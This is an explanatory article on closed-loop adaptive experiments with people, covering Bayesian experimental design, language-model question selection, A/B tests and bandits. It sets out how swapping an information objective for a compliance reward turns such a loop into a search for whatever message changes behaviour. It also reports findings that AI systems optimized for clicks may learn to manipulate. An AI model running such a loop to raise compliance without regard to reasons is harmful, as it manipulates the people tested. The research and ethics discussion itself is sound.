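# Closed-Loop AI Experiments on Human Behavior and Their Dual-Use Risks

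## What a closed-loop experiment on people is

In a closed-loop experiment, an automatic rule uses the responses from each round to decide what the next round tests. When the subjects are people, a program shows someone a question, a message or a task, records the response, revises its estimates and picks what to show next. Computerized adaptive tests have long worked this way in education, moving on to harder questions when someone gets the easy ones right. Some clinical trials use a version of this method, assigning more patients to whichever treatment is doing better. Statisticians were already discussing that design in the 1970s.

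Researchers run such loops to learn how people think, but the same loops can also search for whatever changes people's behavior. The code for the two uses can differ in only a small part.

### A quiz that picks its own questions

In *Active Inference with People*, Gautheron, Jacoby and Harrison (2026) ran a simple loop with 200 participants. The aim was to measure how much each person knew about a subject with as few trivia questions as possible, drawn from a pool of 15. Nobody had measured the questions' difficulty beforehand, so the program had to estimate that too.

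It started from a standard model of test-taking. Each person has an ability, each question has a difficulty, and the chance of a correct answer depends on the gap between them:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

Someone whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance. One unit above it the chance is about 73%, and three units above it about 95%. Before the first answer the program has only vague guesses about all these numbers. It then goes round the following cycle:

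1. **Propose.** For every question still available, the program calculates how much the answer should reduce its uncertainty on average (the expected information gain) and picks the question with the highest value. A question that this person will almost certainly get right, or wrong, scores low.
2. **Show.** The participant sees that question in a web browser.
3. **Measure.** The program records whether the answer is correct.
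4. **Update.** It revises its estimates of the person's ability and the question's difficulty.
5. **Propose again.** It recalculates the value of every remaining question, and stops when even the best one would teach it too little to be worth asking.

The first participants answered nearly all 15 questions because the program had little data yet on which ones were hard. Later participants answered fewer, and the average was 9.9. To check how much information was lost by asking fewer questions, Gautheron and colleagues replayed the procedure on data from people who had answered all 15. In the replay, the loop used 9.6 questions per person and kept 96% of the information about ability that the full set would have given. The same number of questions picked at random yielded less, so the loop's choice of questions mattered.

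In a fixed experiment, the researcher writes the questions, decides how many people will answer, and collects all the data before looking at the results. Most social science works like this. In *Beyond Playing 20 Questions with Nature*, Almaatouq, Griffiths and colleagues call this the "one-at-a-time" approach, in which each study tests a hypothesis by varying one or a few factors and holding everything else constant, and the next team starts again with different settings. They argue that the findings can seldom be combined because nobody has laid out how one study's settings relate to another's. They propose that researchers first map the possible experiments, then repeatedly sample from that map and revise their theories as they go. People could do this by hand, but a closed loop automates roughly the same process.

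Fixed plans still have some advantages. Their data do not depend on a model that may be wrong, whereas a loop with a bad model can keep choosing unhelpful questions and collect poor data. A loop also treats people unequally. In the trivia quiz, late participants were likely to get more accurate scores than early ones, which would matter a lot in a school exam.

### The parts of the loop

The quiz has the same six parts as other closed loops. The *design space* is the set of things the program may show, here 15 questions. Almaatouq and colleagues use the term more broadly, for every combination of setting and population possible in an experiment. The *participants* supply the responses, and the *measurement* is whatever the program records about them. The *model* uses those records to predict responses not in those records. The *objective* is the quantity the loop is designed to maximize,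 and the *selection rule* turns scores on that objective into a choice.

The selection rule can be as simple as "take the highest score". That works badly when the objective is an outcome such as sales, because an option that does poorly by chance in its first few trials may never be tried again. Many loops therefore occasionally try options that seem worse. Bandit algorithms are a family of rules that do this while assigning more people to the better-performing versions during the test.

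People still set the limits of a closed-loop experiment. AutoCog, a system that searches for theories of decision-making, needs a researcher to supply the task, the instructions, the range of permitted experiments, the form a theory may take and two theories to start from. *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI agents then design the experiments, collect the data and revise the theories in repeated cycles. The loop cannot test anything outside the range the researcher permits, and anything the researcher does not measure has no effect on the search.

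### Why software can run every step

Many psychology experiments need only a web page to run in a closed loop, rather than the robot a chemist would need, because participants just look at a screen and press a key. Researchers build these pages from standard templates, which a program can fill in. Prystawski, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Automating the science of mind using agent-driven theory discovery and experimentation*, give this as one reason psychology suits automation, and add that researchers in some branches of the field often write theories as computer code. One task in the paper asks people which of two sequences of coin flips looks more random. A program can list every possible pair of short sequences, and participants answer with a single click.

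The participants come from online recruitment platforms, which keep pools of people willing to do short tasks for pay. Prolific, one of the largest in academic use, offers an application programming interface (API), a set of commands that lets one program operate another. Software can use it to create and publish a study, accept or reject completed work, message participants and pay bonuses. Prolific also provides a connection for AI coding assistants. On its marketing page, *Automate everything with our API*, Prolific invites customers to "Automate every part of your study and data collection" and offers to remove unsuitable submissions with no human involved.

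Free research software connects the parts of these experiments. PsyNet, which ran the trivia quiz, puts the experiment on a server, recruits people through Prolific or similar services, and can pay them. AutoRA's *Automated Research Assistant* uses a "theorist" program to build models from the data and an "experimentalist" program to design the next study, then passes the designs to a recruitment platform.

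Mechanical Turk, the best-known of these platforms, has closed. Abdullahi (2026), in *Amazon Mechanical Turk to Shut Down Sept. 30 After 21 Years*, reported that Amazon had set September 30, 2026 as the closing date for the service, which had supplied human labor for research and AI projects for 21 years. The closure had little effect on the method, since PsyNet and AutoRA already worked with Prolific. However, Lee (2026), in *Changes to key digital platforms may impact Nebraska research projects*, told scientists at the University of Nebraska that affected studies would need a change request to the university's ethics board, which must approve research on people.

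### Changing the objective

Gautheron and colleagues ran a second experiment on the same 200 people with the same PsyNet code. The program's goal changed from measuring what people knew to finding which of 15 questions on American history best separate people with a college education from people without one. Each participant answered five of the questions.

In the first experiment a question's score was its expected information gain, or EIG. In the second, the score had an extra term:

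score(d) = EIG(d) + U(d)

Here d is a question and U(d) is its expected utility, the average reward the program predicts from asking it. The researchers set the reward to be positive when a college-educated person answered correctly or someone without a college education answered wrongly, and negative otherwise. Early in the run the information term dominated, so the program tried weak questions as well as strong ones. By the end it chose only questions with high utility. In simulations on data from real participants, the method identified the best question up to about three times as often as a design that divided the questions evenly.

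None of this influenced anybody, but the reward can be any outcome the program can record. If it is 1 when a person does X, such as clicking, donating or signing a petition, and 0 otherwise, U(d) becomes the predicted share of people who will do X after seeing d. The loop then searches for the d that best influences people to do X. The table compares this hypothetical case with the two real ones.

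| Part | Measuring knowledge | Finding questions that separate groups | Searching for influence (hypothetical) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design space | Trivia questions | Trivia questions | Messages or page designs |
| Measurement | Right or wrong | Right or wrong, plus education | Did X or did not |
| Model | Ability and difficulty | Success rate of each group on each question | Rate of X for each message |
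| Objective | Information | Information plus a match with education | Rate of X, plus some information to guide the search |
| When it stops | When little remains to learn | After five questions per person | When the budget runs out |

Other parts of the experiment change along with the objective. Gautheron and colleagues also replaced the statistical model and the stopping rule between their experiments, and a search for influence needs a different design space, since a trivia question is unlikely to make anyone donate. These changes are still small. The recruitment, web pages, database and updating procedure stay the same, and a language model can write the messages.

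An outcome objective can also be benign. A clinical trial that moves patients to the treatment that works has one, and so would a clinic testing which reminder gets people to their appointments. Whether a search for influence is objectionable depends partly on X and partly on how the winning message works.

### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion influences people through reasons they can examine, while manipulation influences them by deceiving them, exploiting a weakness or bypassing their judgment. Researchers use these terms differently. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, treats manipulation as a harmful kind of persuasion and calls the honest kind "rational persuasion". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* contrasts rational persuasion, which leads people to beliefs they authentically endorse,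 with influence that works without their full awareness or understanding.

Philosophers have not agreed on what makes an influence manipulative. The survey of the debate in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), revised in March 2026, includes these accounts:

- **Hidden influence.** Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum hold that manipulation affects people in ways they are not aware of and could not easily become aware of. This fits subliminal cues and many uses of cognitive bias. It fits nagging and guilt trips poorly, since the target usually notices them.
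- **Trickery.** Robert Noggle's 1996 account is that a manipulator tries to give someone a faulty belief, desire or emotion, such as guilt that the situation does not warrant. Guilt trips now count, hidden or not. Nagging and peer pressure still seem to escape, because they can work without putting any mistaken idea into the target's head.
- **Carelessness about reasons.** For Michael Klenk, a manipulator uses a method while disregarding whether it reveals any reason for the target to do as the manipulator wishes. The fault lies in the influencer's attitude and need not involve a plan to deceive.

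A closed loop that maximizes the rate of X selects messages that get people to do X, whether or not those messages give them a reason to do it. On Klenk's account, if the attitude of the people who started the loop counts, they could be manipulating participants even when the winning message is a sound argument. On the other two accounts, that message would not be manipulative.

Research on AI manipulation has had to account for systems that may have no attitudes. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) sort definitions of manipulation by four features: whether the system has an incentive to change people, whether it acts with intent, whether the influence is covert, and whether it does harm. A system has an incentive when changing people would increase its reward, so a loop built to make a behavior more common has one by design. Intent, in their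 sense, requires something like planning, which a simple selection rule would probably lack. They stress that a system optimized for clicks or approval may learn to manipulate people even if its designers never wanted it to.

A loop that records only behavior cannot distinguish persuasion from manipulation, because it has no data on what people understood or why they agreed. Suppose a hospital tests two leaflets about an operation. The first explains the benefits and risks in full. The second relies on a framing effect that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses: patients seem more willing to have an operation when they hear that 90% survive it than when they hear that 10% die. If 60% of patients accept after reading either leaflet, the program records the same result for both. If the second leaflet gets 62%, the program ranks it above the first.

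More data on behavior would not help, because even a large number of patients could keep choosing at the same rates for different reasons. Akbulut and colleagues faced this problem in experiments with 10,101 people, most of whom discussed public policy, finance or health with an AI model. They measured changes in belief and behavior and called the result "persuasive efficacy" rather than manipulative efficacy, because both honest and manipulative parts of a conversation could have contributed to it. They also counted manipulative cues in the model's responses, but the frequency of those cues did not consistently predict how much people changed. Manipulation can therefore occur even when the success rate is low, and a high rate is only weak evidence of it.

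A loop could also include a follow-up survey on whether people knew what the message was meant to do, or whether they still stood by their choice. Carroll and colleagues caution that people may misjudge how a system affected them, and that being asked can itself prompt them to say yes. Someone could also inspect the messages, but *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) notes that many real exchanges mix rational and manipulative elements.

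### Dual use

Knowledge and tools are dual-use when they can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. The term comes from export rules for goods with both civil and military uses. Biologists faced the same problem with recombinant DNA in the 1970s and again after the 2001 anthrax attacks in the United States. *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models* (2023) uses this history as a model for AI. Language technology researchers have since adopted the idea, and *Thorny Roses* (2023) includes a checklist question about whether others could use their work to manipulate people by spreading misinformation or polarizing users.

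Definitions of dual use differ in how much they cover. *Dual use issues in the field of Natural Language Generation* (2025) contrasts a narrow definition, the intentional and harmful reuse of technology, with a broader one that it prefers. The narrow definition covers someone who uses a psychology lab's software on gullible customers, or who mines the lab's published theory of choice for weaknesses. It does not cover a shop that sets its closed loop to increase sales and gets a deceptive message it never asked for, though the customers are no better off than if the shop had intended the deception.

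A loop can test, drop and replace messages as fast as responses arrive, while ethics boards and regulators usually work only as fast as people can read documents. Such loops might find manipulation techniques faster than reviewers can catch them.

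## How Bayesian design chooses the most informative question

The trivia quiz picked each question by its expected information gain. This measure comes from Bayesian experimental design, a branch of statistics for calculating which experiment to run. Researchers write competing theories as models that predict responses, and a program calculates which question would best tell the theories apart.

### Prior, likelihood and posterior

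Suppose researchers have two theories about why people give to charity. The impact theory is that people give when they learn what their money will achieve, and the social theory is that they give when they learn that others have given. The program can show one of two messages and then ask whether the reader will donate £1. The impact message describes only what the money will achieve, while the mixed message briefly describes both that and other people's donations.

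The *prior* is the probability of each theory before the next answer, here 50% each. The *likelihood* is the probability of an answer if a given theory is true. For the impact message, the probability of a yes is 0.9 under the impact theory and 0.1 under the social theory. For the mixed message, the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.5.

Once somebody answers, Bayes' rule combines the prior and the likelihood into a *posterior*, the revised probability of each theory. If one person reads the impact message and says yes, then:

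P(impact theory | yes) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

That answer raises the probability of the impact theory from 50% to 90%, and a no would have lowered it to 10%. A yes to the mixed message would have raised it only to about 55%.

### Expected information gain

The program has to choose a message before it knows the answer, so it needs a way to score messages in advance. It measures uncertainty as entropy. For a yes/no answer with probability p of a yes, the entropy in bits is:

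H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

An even chance has an entropy of 1 bit, a 90% chance about 0.47 bits, and a certainty 0. The expected information gain of a question x is then:

EIG(x) = entropy of the predicted answers to x − average entropy of the answers under each theory

The predicted distribution of answers is the average of the theories' predictions, weighted by how probable each theory is. Its entropy measures how hard the answer currently is to guess. Some of that difficulty would remain even if we knew which theory was true, because people's answers vary. The entropy under each theory, averaged across the theories with the same weights, measures this part. Subtracting it leaves the uncertainty that comes from not knowing which theory is true.

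| Message | Yes, if impact theory true | Yes, if social theory true | Predicted yes | Entropy of predicted answers | Average entropy under each theory | Gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impact | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 1.0000 | 0.4690 | 0.5310 |
| Mixed | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.9928 | 0.9855 | 0.0073 |

One answer to the impact message gives about 70 times as much information as one answer to the mixed message. The information from the impact message can also be calculated from the posterior. The program starts with 1 bit of uncertainty about the theories. Either answer makes one theory 90% likely and the other 10%, which leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty, a reduction of 0.53 bits.

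A question can have an unpredictable answer and still be useless. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a game of guessing a famous person, in which the player already knows that the person is a man born in the 20th century. The answer to whether he is European has an entropy of 0.97 bits. Only 0.17 bits would remain for someone who knew who he was, so the question's information gain is 0.80 bits. The answer to whether he prefers thrash metal to death metal is almost as unpredictable, at 0.89 bits, but 0.88 bits would remain even for someone who knew who he was, so the gain is 0.01 bits. The paper traces this measure of information gain to a 1956 paper by the statistician Dennis Lindley.

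### Repeating the calculation after every answer

A sequential design runs the same cycle as the trivia quiz, but keeps track of how probable each theory is. In each round, the program goes through these steps:

1. For every question, calculate how probable each answer is under each theory.
2. Average these predictions, giving more weight to the theories that are currently more probable.
3. Ask the question with the highest expected information gain.
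4. Update the theories with Bayes' rule, and use the posterior as the prior for the next round.

In the charity example, suppose the first reader of the impact message said yes. The probability that the next reader will say yes to it is now 0.82, and the expected gain from showing it again drops from 0.53 to 0.21 bits. The expected gain from the mixed message is less than 0.003 bits, so the program shows the impact message again. A second yes raises the probability of the impact theory to almost 99%. A no returns both theories to 50%, so a single surprising answer can increase uncertainty even though information gain is positive on average.

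### Adaptive design optimization

Cavagnaro, Myung, Pitt and colleagues brought this method to cognitive science in 2010 under the name adaptive design optimization (ADO). *Online Simulator-Based Experimental Design for Cognitive Model Selection* (Aushev, Putkonen and colleagues, 2023) reports that researchers have since used ADO to study memory and decision-making.

A memory experiment shows why the calculation helps. Suppose a researcher must decide how long to wait before testing whether people recall a word. One theory puts the chance of recall after t minutes at e^(−0.15t), and another puts it at 1/√(1 + t). After 8 minutes the theories predict 30% and 33% recall, so a test then would barely distinguish them. Their predictions differ by 14 percentage points after 3 minutes and by 17 after 30. Although those gaps are similar, the expected information gain is 0.014 bits at 3 minutes and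 0.07 bits at 30. This is because the exponential theory predicts that hardly anyone will remember the word after 30 minutes, so even one correct answer is strong evidence against it.

Real theories also have adjustable parameters, such as how fast a person forgets. Two forgetting curves that are far apart for one person may cross for another. ADO therefore averages a design's score over the possible parameter values and responses, weighted by their probability.

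The best question also depends on what the researchers want to know. Valentin, Kleinegesse and colleagues give the example of a political survey item in *Designing optimal behavioral experiments using machine learning*. A moderate statement is likely to be the most informative for placing an ordinary person on a left-right scale, because most people would reject an extreme one. A polarizing statement is likely to work better for picking out extremists at one end of the scale.

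### Theories that can only be simulated

ADO needs a formula for the likelihood, but many theories of behavior do not have one. These theories are computer programs that simulate a person's choices, often with hidden steps such as a change of strategy. Anyone can run the program, but computing the likelihood requires adding up the probabilities of all the different hidden steps that could have led to the same choices, which can take too long. Statisticians call such a likelihood intractable.

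Valentin and colleagues used machine learning to avoid the problem. For each candidate experiment, they simulated 50,000 sets of responses from the theories under comparison. They then trained a neural network to give a score T to any pairing of a theory with a set of responses. Some pairs matched, meaning that the theory had produced those responses, and others combined a theory with responses picked without regard to it. Training raised this quantity as far as possible:

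average of T over matched pairs − average of e^(T − 1) over the other pairs

Apart from sampling error, this estimate never exceeds the true expected information gain, and it is usable if the network is well trained. If all the theories predict the same behavior in an experiment, the network cannot distinguish matched pairs from the others, and the estimate stays near zero. A search program evaluated 400 experiments this way to find good ones. The trained network also gives the posterior for a real participant in a fraction of a second.

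They tested the method on the bandit task, in which people choose repeatedly between options with unknown chances of a reward, much like slot machines. The study compared three theories of what people do:

- **Win-stay.** People tend to repeat a choice that has just paid. Otherwise they try options that look promising.
- **Sticky.** People mostly take the option with the best record and sometimes choose at random, with an added tendency to repeat their last choice or to avoid it.
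- **Hidden state.** People switch between a mood for exploring and a mood for exploiting what they know, partly in response to rewards.

The 326 participants, recruited through Prolific, each played five blocks of 30 choices among three options. The program used two blocks to identify the theory that best fitted each person and the other three to estimate that theory's parameters. About half of the participants got ordinary designs, with the middling reward probabilities usual in this research. The rest got optimized designs, which were much more extreme. In one block, two options never gave a reward and the third gave one 60% of the time. In another, two options always gave a reward and the third never did. People gain nothing by switching between two options that always give a reward, so any switching reveals a taste for variety that random rewards would obscure.

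The optimized designs generally left less uncertainty, both about the best theory for each person and about its parameters. They also led to different conclusions:

| Best-fitting theory | Optimized designs | Ordinary designs |
|---|---|---|
| Win-stay | 62 people (37%) | 57 people (36%) |
| Sticky | 75 people (45%) | 22 people (14%) |
| Hidden state | 29 people (18%) | 81 people (51%) |

Because the researchers assigned people to designs at random, the difference must come from the designs. Valentin and colleagues suggest that earlier findings in favor of win-stay may need reinterpreting. They also suggest that people may change strategy to suit the rewards on offer, which none of the three theories allows. If so, the optimized experiment gave a more confident answer about how people behave when rewards are reliable, and that answer may not hold with other rewards.

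Other researchers have applied the approach to larger designs. *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) describes a way to choose the whole environment in which someone's behavior should reveal the most about how they think.

### Choosing the next question in real time

Valentin and colleagues worked out their designs before the experiment began, but a program that recalculates after every response has to do it while the participant waits. Aushev and colleagues developed a faster method for theories without a likelihood. It keeps a sample of plausible theories and parameter values, and picks the experiment in which their simulated behavior varies most. In most of the test cases, all of which used simulated participants, this took less than a minute, compared with an hour for competing methods.

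Researchers can also do nearly all the computation in advance. For *Deep Adaptive Design* (2021), Foster, Ivanova and colleagues trained a neural network, called a policy, to take the questions and answers so far and return the next question. During training, a program simulates a participant with known characteristics and runs a whole experiment on them. It then checks how well the answers distinguish that participant from other simulated ones, and adjusts the policy to make them easier to tell apart. The finished policy does not need to score the possible questions one by one.

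One test concerned how people value money now against money later. Each of 20 questions offered a choice between some amount today and £100 after a delay, and the policy chose the amount and the delay. The policy performed better than a fixed list of questions written by a psychologist, and better than an adaptive method that was built partly for this task and used far more computing.

Because a policy of this kind does not change once the experiment starts, its performance depends on how well the simulated participants resemble real ones. *Step-DAD* (2025) describes a compromise that trains a policy in advance and then updates it periodically with incoming data.

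#### Designs that use language models

The methods above choose among designs in a set format, such as an amount and a delay. A language model can write questions in ordinary language and predict how someone would answer them, so there are far more designs to choose from. In Choudhury and colleagues' BED-LLM, the model lists possible answers to the overall problem, such as the famous person to be guessed in a game of Twenty Questions, and discards those that conflict with earlier replies. It then writes several candidate questions, and a program calculates the expected information gain of each from the model's predictions. In Twenty Questions, this method raised the success rate by an average of 37.4 percentage points compared with simply telling the model to ask good questions.

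The calculation is slow, so researchers have tried to train the model to ask informative questions itself. *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (2026), by Hartmann and colleagues, uses the model's own predictions to guide this training. *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), by Kriz, Berthon and colleagues, instead uses a larger model to predict the answers, and rewards a small model for reasoning its way to informative questions about animals. After this training, the small model also got better at guessing plants, celebrities and countries. It took 39 seconds per game, compared with about 40 minutes for BED-LLM.

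It is less clear how far the skill carries over to other tasks. Kriz and colleagues trained another version on guessing games about diseases and had it question a simulated patient. On 92 cases from medical specialties outside its training, the accuracy of the final diagnosis rose from 84.8% to 90.2%. The standard errors were between three and four points, so some of the gain could be due to chance. *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026), which taught language models to imitate a Bayesian question-asker, found no comparable transfer to tasks left out of training.

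### Wrong theories, greedy choices and order effects

Expected information gain assumes that one of the theories is true. When they are all false, the program can still assign one of them a probability close to 1. Suppose that half of all readers say yes to the charity's impact message, for reasons that neither theory covers. Each yes multiplies the odds in favor of the impact theory by 9, and each no divides them by 9. If 53 of 100 readers happen to say yes, the odds favor the impact theory by 9⁶, or more than 530,000, to 1, and if 47 do, they favor the social theory by the same amount.

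*Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* (Sloman and colleagues, 2022) showed that wrong models lead to biased conclusions in adaptive designs, and that models that predict more random variation in responses reduce the bias. In the charity example, if the theories predicted 0.7 and 0.3 instead of 0.9 and 0.1, the final odds would be about 160 to 1. Those odds are still far too high, but later answers could reverse them much more easily.

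An overly narrow set of theories also distorts the choice of questions. Kriz and colleagues trained one version of their model only on mammals, then had it guess animals of every kind. During its training, asking whether the animal was a mammal had an expected gain of about zero, since the answer was always yes. This version did worse than one trained on varied animals even when the target was a mammal, and much worse when it was not.

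Valentin and colleagues recommend requiring the program to use varied designs, or picking several high-scoring designs that should bring out different kinds of behavior. They also recommend simulating the theories beforehand and comparing their predictions with the real data afterwards. These precautions are not a complete remedy. Aushev and colleagues note that no method of optimal design can guarantee the right answer when the models fit badly.

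Most sequential designs are also greedy: they look only one question ahead. For example, one test might detect a disease only in children and another only in adults. A patient's age gives no information about whether they are ill, so a greedy program gives the question about age a score of zero, although the answer would show which test to use. Kriz and colleagues tried a task with this structure. A model rewarded for the information gained over two steps learned to ask for the background first, and was much better at identifying the disease than one rewarded for a single step. Looking ahead helped less in ordinary games of Twenty Questions.

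The usual calculation also assumes that each answer depends only on the question and the person, not on what came earlier. But people get tired, and they learn. Someone who has found an option that always pays will probably look for one in the next block. Valentin and colleagues add that participants may notice an experiment adapting to them and behave differently as a result. A theory can include such effects, but only if the researchers think of them. Presenting the most informative questions first adds to the problem, because it confounds a question's content with its position. Prystawski and colleagues, whose AI agents select questions by expected information gain, mistakenly ordered questions this way in their coin-flip experiments.

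### Can random experiments do better?

Marina Dubova, Arseny Moskvichev and Kevin Zollman have argued that theories may, in general, be a bad guide to choosing experiments. The Santa Fe Institute's *Reassessing the scientific method* (2026) summarizes their simulations, which appeared in *Collective Intelligence* in February 2026. Simulated scientists collected data about an artificial world, built theories to summarize the data and shared what they found. Some chose experiments to confirm a theory, to falsify one or to settle a disagreement between two, and others chose at random. Those who chose at random ended up with the best theories. Those who followed theories rated their own success highly because their data were narrower and easier to explain.

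Dubova's simulated scientists were simple neural networks and their world was a statistical distribution, so the result may not carry over to psychology, and Dubova does not advise scientists to choose experiments at random. *An Evaluation of Experimental Sampling Strategies for Autonomous Empirical Research* (Musslick, Hewson and colleagues, 2023) tested an earlier version of the claim on something closer to psychology. The team, which included Dubova, used four established models of human cognition to generate artificial data on categorization, risky choices, color naming and task switching. A program fitted a standard regression to the data, chose ten new conditions, and repeated this 50 times. Its predictions for the full range of conditions showed how much it had learned.

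The team compared four strategies with random choice on each of the four models. Across these 16 comparisons, the strategies beat random choice once, lost eight times and did about equally well seven times. The one win was in the task on risky choices, where the strategy was falsification, which looked for conditions where the current theory should fail. Picking the conditions where two regressions disagreed most, which is similar in aim to maximizing information gain, lost to random choice on all four models.

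Narrow sampling, which both Musslick and colleagues and Dubova's team blame, is unlikely to be the full explanation. Picking the conditions where the regression's predictions were least certain produced responses with even less variety, yet it matched random choice on three of the four models. The regressions may matter more. They only roughly approximated the models that produced the data, so the program was always comparing theories that were at least partly wrong. Including the true theory among the candidates would be a fairer test of information gain, though scientists can rarely be sure they have included it.

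Jessica (2022), in *How much should theories guide learning through experiments?*, a blog post about the 2022 preprint, questions whether random choice is possible in practice, because researchers must first decide which set of experiments to sample from, and that takes some theory of what matters. She nevertheless finds the worry about narrow data plausible, and suggests that researchers define the range of situations they care about and sample it more evenly. Dubova replied in the comments that a perfectly theory-free experiment is probably unachievable, but that perfect falsification may be too. Another commenter recalled a dispute about whether people play games as economic theory predicts. Supporters and opponents had each tended to choose games that favored their own side, until other researchers proposed testing the theory on randomly selected games.

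A program can also combine the two approaches. Prystawski and colleagues acknowledge Dubova's objection, and in one follow-up experiment they chose half the questions by information gain and half at random. Choosing some questions at random is somewhat less efficient, but it produces data that do not depend on the current theories.

### Replacing information with influence

Information gain is one case of a more general rule. Choudhury and colleagues give it as choosing the design x that maximizes the expected value of a utility U, which can depend on the theory θ, the answer y and the design:

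best x = the x with the highest average of U(θ, y, x), over all θ and y, weighted by p(θ) p(y | θ, x)

The researcher sets U to log₂[p(θ | y, x) / p(θ)] to search for information. This is the amount by which the answer raises the probability of the true theory, measured on a logarithmic scale. The researcher can search for influence instead by changing only U to the reward described earlier, which is 1 if the person complies and 0 if not.

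The new utility can reverse the choice of message. In the charity example, the impact message has an information gain of 0.53 bits, compared with 0.007 for the mixed message. But the program predicts that 50% of readers will donate after the impact message and 55% after the mixed one. With donations as the utility, it selects the mixed message, even though the responses would provide almost no information about why people give.

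Some information is still useful to a program designed to raise donations. Suppose it shows the impact message to one person before choosing a message for everyone else. The trial loses an expected 0.05 donations. If the person says yes, the program should keep using the impact message, which now has an expected success rate of 82%. If not, it should use the mixed message, which has an expected success rate of 51%. The two outcomes are equally likely, so the average rate for later readers rises from 55% to 66.5%.

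False theories are also less of an obstacle when the goal is only to increase donations. A program designed to explain why people give can go badly wrong if neither theory it compares is true. But a program can test messages without any theory by showing each one to enough people and counting how many agree to give. This will probably identify the more effective message, even if nobody learns why it works.

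## How automated A/B tests and bandits choose the most effective message

Companies already choose messages by counting responses, usually with an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to two or more versions of a product or message and compares the results. A shop might send its old email subject line to a random half of its customers and a new one to the other half. Since only chance decides who gets which line, a difference in open rates too large to be luck must come from the line itself.

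In an ordinary A/B test, people write the versions of the message, divide the users in advance, read the result and decide what to test next, so the test is not a closed loop. Software can now do all of these jobs. Bandit algorithms divide the users, language models write the versions, and some AI agents also choose the next test.

### How often a test finds an improvement

Spotify's *What is a Product Experimentation?* reports that over 300 teams at the music service run more than 10,000 experiments a year on 750 million users. Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022), in *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*, report that larger companies start over 100 new treatments (versions under test) every business day. Even so, companies run short of users to test on. According to *Beyond Winning*, also from Spotify, the company ran 520 experiments in one year on the home screen of its mobile app alone, and constantly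 struggled to fit in more.

Most tests do not find an improvement. Kohavi and colleagues collected rough success rates from several companies and calculated how many of the apparent wins would be false:

| Company | Ideas that improve the product | Apparent wins that are false |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 33% | 5.9% |
| Bing | 15% | 15.0% |
| Booking.com, Google Ads, Netflix | 10% | 22.0% |
| Airbnb search | 8% | 26.4% |

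The last column shows the share of wins that are false. For example, suppose a company runs 1,000 tests and 10% of its ideas work. If each test has an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement, the company finds 80 of the 100 good ideas. The usual threshold for statistical significance also lets 2.5% of useless ideas pass as improvements, which adds about 22 false wins from the other 900. So about 22 of 102 wins, or 22%, are false.

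Small tests are much less reliable. Kohavi and colleagues discuss a published test in which 3 of 82 visitors to one web page became customers, compared with 12 of 75 visitors to another, an apparent increase of 337%. A test of that size had only about a 3% chance of detecting a 10% improvement. Even at Microsoft's success rate, they calculate a 63% chance that such a win is a false positive. When a small test does detect a real effect, it usually exaggerates the size, which statisticians call the winner's curse. This happens because only a result inflated by chance is large enough to pass the significance threshold.

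In the parts of Spotify that run about 80% of its experiments, about 12% of tests find a winner. The company considers about 64% informative, because it also counts tests that reliably detect harm or show that a change has no meaningful effect.

### Thompson sampling

In an evenly split test, half of the users get the worse version until the test ends. A bandit algorithm reduces that share by sending more users the version that is performing better as results come in.

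Thompson sampling, a bandit method from 1933, shows each version with a probability equal to its chance of being the best. Russo, Van Roy and colleagues (2017), in *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling*, apply it to problems such as product selection and recommendation. With two versions of a message, A and B, it works as follows:

1. **Start with a prior.** The program gives each version a flat prior, which treats every click rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely.
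2. **Collect some data.** It shows each version to 200 people. A gets 10 clicks and B gets 16.
3. **Update.** Bayes' rule turns each flat prior into a curve of plausible click rates. The curve for A is a Beta(11, 191) distribution, with an average of 5.4%, and the curve for B is a Beta(17, 185) distribution, with an average of 8.4%. In each pair of numbers, the first is the clicks plus one and the second is the people who did not click plus one.
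4. **Draw.** For the next visitor, the program draws one random click rate from each curve and shows the version with the higher draw. If it draws 4.9% for A and 8.1% for B, the visitor sees B. If it draws 7.3% for A and 6.6% for B, the visitor sees A.
5. **Repeat.** It records whether the visitor clicks, updates the curve for that version and draws again.

The two curves overlap, but there is about an 88% probability that B is better than A, so the draw for B is higher about 88% of the time and about 88% of the next visitors see B. Many companies update in batches instead of after every visitor. In a batch of 200, about 176 people would see B and 24 would see A. If 14 of the 176 and 1 of the 24 clicked, the probability that B is better would rise to about 92%, and about 8% of the next batch would see A.

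A conventional test would treat the first 400 results as inconclusive, since two identical versions would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. The bandit acts on this weak evidence immediately but keeps showing A to some people, so it can recover if B's early lead was due to chance. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that this rule explores automatically, because the program's draws lead it to try many options while it is uncertain.

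### Learning what works for whom

A contextual bandit also uses information about each person. Suppose that 12% of new customers click on message A and 6% on message B, while 4% of existing customers click on A and 10% on B. If the two groups are the same size, each message has an overall click rate of 8%, and an ordinary A/B test shows no difference. A contextual bandit learns to show A to new customers and B to existing ones, which raises the overall rate to 11%.

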